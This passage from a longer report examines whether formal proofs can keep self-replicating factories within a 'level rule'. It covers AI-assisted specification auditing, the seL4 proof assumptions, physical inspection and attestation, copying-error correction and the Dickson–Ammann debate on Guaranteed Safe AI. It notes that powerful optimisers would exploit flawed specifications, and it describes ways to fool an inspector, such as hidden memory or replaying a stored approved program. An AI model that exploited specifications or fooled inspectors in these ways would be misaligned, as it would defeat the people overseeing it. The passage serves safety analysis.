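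Ma and colleagues used several tests like this. The unrepaired software had to fail the new specification. They also changed a correct program one operation at a time and required most of the altered versions to fail. AI systems then tried to write incorrect programs that met the specification, and looked for correct behaviour that the specification ruled out. Go Check Yourself tested the invariant subspace statement in a similar way. After the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the statement, Lean rejected the proof, and the auditors separately proved that the altered statement is false.

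Ye and colleagues let the AI systems submit proofs that no program could meet a given specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed specification errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't detect a specification that is consistent but wrong, such as the one that an empty list satisfies.

Amster and colleagues tried to catch those errors by translating the formal statement back into plain English. One AI model describes the statement without seeing the original request, so it can't repeat what the author meant. A second model compares that description with the request. They tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and statements in four formal languages, and scored it by averaging the share of good statements it accepted and the share of bad ones it caught. It scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, compared with 83.0% to 88.9% for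 a single model that saw both texts and a list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

The translation method did better on average, but it caught only 88.4% of the bad Lean statements, while the single model caught 95.9%. Most of the translation method's advantage came from accepting more good statements. An inspector who mainly wants to keep forbidden machines out might do better to use both methods and investigate whenever either flags a problem. Most of the errors in the test were artificial, such as a changed number or a reversed condition, and a capable builder might find much subtler ones.

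*AfterVibe* (2026) cites research in which running a specification on examples exposed errors that AI judges had missed. But examples reveal only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and a stronger builder may think of others. An inspector could publish the statement of the level rule and pay outsiders for any design that satisfies it but defeats its purpose. This would be worthwhile because one statement can serve for every factory, so each flaw needs correcting only once.

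## Whether a verified design settles what the physical machine does

Even a valid proof of the right statement is about a mathematical description of a factory, not the real factory the inspector has to license. The company may build something other than what it described. Its machines may miscopy their instructions or receive information the proof left out. The surroundings may also differ from what the proof assumed.

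### What the seL4 proofs assume

The verified seL4 operating-system kernel shows how much even a very thorough proof leaves out. The proofs establish that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. On some processors they extend to the binary code that actually runs, so nobody there has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains, including these assumptions:

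| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | A mistake that reviewers missed |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | The same |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A defect, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit |
| No other device writes to the kernel's memory | A faulty or hostile device with direct access to memory |
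| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | Differences in timing that reveal a secret |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, so their proof that secrets don't leak holds only for the channels in the model, which don't include timing. According to seL4's summary of its proofs, some of the proved properties hold only on certain processors and configurations.

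The developers consider this list an achievement, because checking a few specific assumptions takes far less work than checking thousands of lines of code. They think people could eventually prove the assumptions about assembly and start-up code too. But some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and these have to be checked by other means. The developers worry much more about these assumptions than about a mistake in their proof checker.

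The assumption about memory has a close counterpart in a factory. A welding arm with a second set of controls would bypass the levelled language's build instruction, much as a network card with direct memory access can bypass the kernel's protections.

### The machine that was built

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, asks how anyone can know that the machine in a proof is the machine in front of them. Its circuits may contain manufacturing defects or a hidden back door. An inspector can check the finished machine in several ways, and each can miss something:

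| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the machine and count its parts | Extra or missing parts | A part that looks right but works differently |
| X-ray it | Wrong wiring, hidden compartments | Changes inside a chip that are too small to see |
| Read the stored program | An altered program | A second memory that the inspector doesn't know about |
| Run test orders | Faults that appear early | A response to an order that nobody tried |
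| Take it apart | Most physical changes | Changes someone makes after reassembly |

If the machine itself reports what is in its memory, it could send the inspector a stored copy of the approved program while running a different one. The inspector can prevent this by filling the memory with random data before loading the approved program. Once the data has arrived, the inspector sends a new random number and asks for a short code calculated from that number and all the data. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that kept a hidden kilobyte would have no room for a kilobyte of the data and would almost certainly return the wrong code. The test doesn't work if the machine has a hidden memory chip or a radio link to a computer that stores the data.

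Taking machines apart is expensive, so an inspector might dismantle only a sample, say 50 out of 1,000. If a careless supplier has put the wrong part in 100 of the 1,000, the inspector has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If the company has deliberately altered a single machine, the chance of finding it is 5%. Sampling is a good way to find common defects, but it would probably miss a single machine of full rank, which is enough to start an endless line.

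Dickson points out that a full physical inspection would require detailed specifications and the ability to take a machine apart down to its smallest components, and that such access creates security risks. The user of an AI system on the internet can't inspect any of it. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive, continuous inspections.

Nora Ammann, who works on the British programme Safeguarded AI, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular system. Secure hardware could, for example, sign a statement about which program it is running. Ammann accepts that people would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. The signature also provides no information about the arms and motors attached to the computer. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later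 account of the programme, Ammann still treats this as an open problem and says that several existing fields, including supply-chain security, bear on it but need further work.

No factory builds anything exactly, so a proof about one exact arrangement of parts would be useless. The inspector can instead ask for a proof that assumes less about the machine. If the proof covers every arm between 1.9 and 2.1 metres long, the inspector only has to measure the arm roughly. If it relies only on the motors being wired through the gate, the inspector can check that wiring and ignore details such as the paint.

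### Errors that descendants inherit

The inspector can examine the first factory closely, but machines will build its descendants from instructions that other machines have copied. Taylor explains in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that if a copying error in von Neumann's scheme changes only the part of the tape that describes the by-product machine D, the parent can still reproduce, and its descendants inherit the change. Von Neumann wanted this because he was trying to explain how machines could evolve.

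The change can appear on the tape one generation before it appears in a body. A parent may build its child correctly but give it a faulty copy of the tape. An inspector who examined only the child's body would find nothing wrong, but the grandchild would be different. Doubrovinski uses inheritance to distinguish an object's code from its machine. Offspring inherit changes to the code but not to the machine, because the code determines how to rebuild the machine. A bent arm is therefore less worrying than a wrong bit on the tape, unless the arm damages tapes.

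Von Neumann believed that an error in the description of the constructor itself would make the offspring sterile. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, disagree. They used Tierra, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory. Their first program reproduced by using a lookup table to translate a description of itself that included the table. In preliminary experiments, programs with altered tables appeared and produced offspring like themselves. When the researchers put one such descendant's description into the original program, the program did not produce that descendant, because it translated the description differently.

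The machine built from a tape depends on the constructor that reads it. A tape that makes the original constructor build a harmless harvester might make an altered one build something else. So an inspector can't rely on reading the tape alone and needs to know that both the tape and the constructor are unchanged.

Freitas and Merkle want engineers to design self-replicating machines that can't evolve. They suggest giving up universal construction and using a blueprint that lists the pieces and their positions instead of a recipe that lists the building steps. A change to an early step of a recipe can alter everything that follows, producing large variations that selection can act on. They also cite Drexler, who thought that mechanical replicators are brittle and that making one capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Broadcasting instructions to the machines restricts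 evolution further, since they have no instruction tape of their own to pass on.

Brittleness makes open-ended evolution unlikely, but a much smaller change can break the level rule. The small plant described earlier subtracts one from a counter before it builds each product. If an error removes that subtraction, a level-5 plant can build level-5 plants indefinitely without any further evolution.

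Error correction can make such accidents extremely rare. Suppose every machine carries a billion-bit tape, and each bit has a one in 10¹⁰ chance of changing when a machine copies it. Suppose also that 1,000 of the bits are critical, so that a change to any of them makes a machine ignore its level. Each machine could carry three copies of the tape and take a majority vote on every bit before writing new copies. A wrong bit is then passed on only if at least two of the three copies have changed in the same place, which has a chance of about 3 × (10⁻¹⁰)², or 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

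| Chance that | One tape | Three tapes and a vote | The same, with one voting circuit in a million broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| one copying changes the tape | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| the tape changes within 100 generations of one line | 99.995% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |
| a critical bit changes somewhere in a million copyings | 9.5% | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁷ |

A population that doubles twenty times makes about a million copies. Without correction, it has nearly a one in ten chance of producing a machine that ignores its level. With correction, the chance is negligible even if some of the voting circuits are broken, though the broken circuits make it about three thousand times higher than the simple calculation gives. A machine with a broken circuit writes all three new tapes from a single old one, so it copies any error on that tape to all three, and later votes preserve the error.

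### Information from outside

Even with perfect copying, a machine may learn something new and therefore build something that nobody could find in its design. There is a mathematical limit on what it can build without learning anything new. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of x. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

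Suppose a machine M is closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside except identical parts, and deterministic, meaning that its present state fixes its next one. If M finishes a product y at step t, one can describe y by giving M and t to a simulator, which runs M for t steps and prints a description of the machine just finished. Standard facts that Doubrovinski lists then give

K(y) ≤ K(M) + K(t) + c,

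where the constant c covers the simulator and is the same for every M and t. The number t adds little. A controller that takes a million steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in thirty years. One can write any number up to that size with 50 bits, plus about 11 more to mark where the number ends. So nothing the factory builds in thirty years can be more than about 61 bits plus the constant more complex than the factory itself.

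The term for t is necessary because a universal constructor with a short program could go through all possible tapes in order, build whatever each one described, and so eventually build machines of any complexity. But it would try around 2^1,000,000,000 other tapes before reaching a particular random billion-bit one, so writing down t would take about a billion bits, which would account for the complexity of the product.

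The limit disappears when the machine is open. If it receives information z from outside, the formula becomes

K(y) ≤ K(M) + K(z) + K(t) + c,

and z can be as complex as anything the owner cares to send. A universal constructor of fixed complexity can build a machine of any complexity from a long enough tape. Learning has the same effect. A camera that records a million bits a second takes in as many bits as a billion-bit design in about 17 minutes, though most of them would be useless for building anything. Help from people, other machines, or a source of random numbers also counts as outside information.

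Complexity is a poor measure of level, even for closed machines. A machine and its exact copy have the same complexity, so the limit allows endless self-copying. It also allows endless improvement. In Myhill's line of machines, each machine can prove more theorems than its parent, yet one can describe the millionth by giving the first machine and the number 1,000,000. The millionth is far more capable than the first but at most a few dozen bits more complex, apart from the constant. Conversely, a heap of randomly arranged bricks can be more complex than a universal constructor.

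A law could still require complexity to fall with each generation, and every line would then have to end. But a company could fill its factory's memory with a billion random digits and have each copy delete a thousand of them, which would work like the spare washers. The inspector also couldn't measure the complexity of every design. If a program could, a slightly longer program could search for the first text with a complexity of more than a billion bits and print it. Unless the measuring program was itself about a billion bits long, the longer program would be a description of that text in fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the text's complexity.

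A proof can still hold when information enters from outside. The proof for the small plant covers every possible series of orders, which a simulation with a fixed list of orders can't do. But even the proof covers only the channels in its model. A technician who replaces the control chip sends information into the factory without placing an order, and so does a neighbouring machine that rewrites the factory's memory. The inspector has to find these channels and either block them or include them in the proof, as with direct memory access in seL4.

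### Whether anyone can model the surroundings

Dickson mainly criticizes a different part of the model, the description of the world around the machine. The immediate targets were Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and the world-model framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that engineers have never proved how a physical system will behave in the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal errors, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

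Biological threats look even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for twenty minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state. Researchers at Google needed years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the work produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help build such models. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that one such proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

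Ammann replied that an imprecise model can still be useful if it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more (a sound overapproximation). For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann suggested that one could similarly show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could let it into a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, just as a sound inspector refuses some permitted factories.

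A guarantee doesn't require a complete simulation. Engineers often prove limits without calculating every detail, as when they use the conservation of energy to show how high a pendulum can swing. But whether an overapproximation is sound depends on facts about the world, and a proof doesn't cover any way for harm to happen that its model omits. For example, a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy crops, and a list of the proteins on human cells might be incomplete.

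Ammann also pointed out that a guarantee can be a proven limit on the probability of failure, such as 1%, rather than a promise that nothing will ever go wrong. Engineers can monitor a system while it runs and have a simpler backup controller take over if observations stop matching the model. With that backup in place, the main controller only has to keep the system in states from which the backup can recover, and people may be able to verify that by checking just a few steps ahead.

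In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro told Hatfield-Dodds that he and Tegmark had not proposed a system to determine automatically which DNA sequences are safe for people. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, and the build gate works in a similar way, checking that a model is approved without predicting what it will do. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and it could approve a dangerous one by mistake.

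One critic, who had attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, complained that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about general AI when they argue that guarantees are needed. The complaint is fair, and Ammann had acknowledged that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The critic also objected that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model being correct, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't.

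Some supporters have since taken a position closer to Dickson's. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) distinguishes the gap between a program and its specification from the gap between the specification and the world. Proofs close only the first, so the post treats them as one layer of protection among several. It lists mechanical engineering among the fields where a powerful optimiser would exploit the specifications, so the problem would also affect a factory inspector.

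In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) also announced that the Safeguarded AI programme would broaden its tools beyond controlling physical systems to include software and hardware verification. The leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, and by May 2026, according to Ammann, cybersecurity was the initial focus for applications. Dalrymple attributed the 2025 change to the speed of AI progress and the faster feedback in information technology, not to any failure to model the physical world. Still, the programme moved towards a field where people can describe a system's surroundings much more precisely.

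The level rule needs a far simpler world model than a virus does, but that model can also be wrong. For example, a company might prove that its harvesters can't build because they can't make control units. If somebody leaves a pallet of control units in the field, the harvesters may be able to assemble copies of themselves, and the proof won't apply.

### What measurement can settle

An inspector can find many ordinary differences between a design and a machine by measuring arms, tracing wires and repeating the inspection every year. Copying errors can be measured too. If a copier makes no mistakes in n bits, and errors are independent, the inspector can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Checking thirty error-free copies of the billion-bit tape could therefore support the rate of one in 10¹⁰. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one voting circuit in a million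 is broken, the inspector would have to test three million circuits without finding a failure, which is expensive but possible.

The smallest figures in the table are calculated because they are too small to measure directly. To confirm by testing that the chance of changing a critical bit in a single copying is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, an inspector would need to observe about 10¹⁷ copyings without such a change. The figure comes from multiplying the error rates of separate tapes, which is valid only if the tapes fail independently. A burst of radiation or a design fault could damage all three tapes in the same place. The inspector can look for shared causes of failure and store the tapes apart, but has to rely on the model for the final number.

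The inspector can measure how much outside information passes through a known channel, or put the factory in a shielded building to block radio signals. No measurement can show that the list of channels is complete. Monitoring the surroundings has the same limit, because a monitor can detect a departure from the model only in something it records. It may also detect the departure too late to prevent a forbidden build.

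The inspector can reduce this dependence by preferring proofs that assume less about the world. A proof that harvesters can't build depends on how people behave if it assumes that nobody will ever leave control units nearby. A proof that limits the number of builders by the tungsten each one needs depends on how much tungsten is within reach and on machines being unable to make it from other elements. Geologists can survey the site for tungsten, and the chemistry is about as well tested as any part of a model can be.
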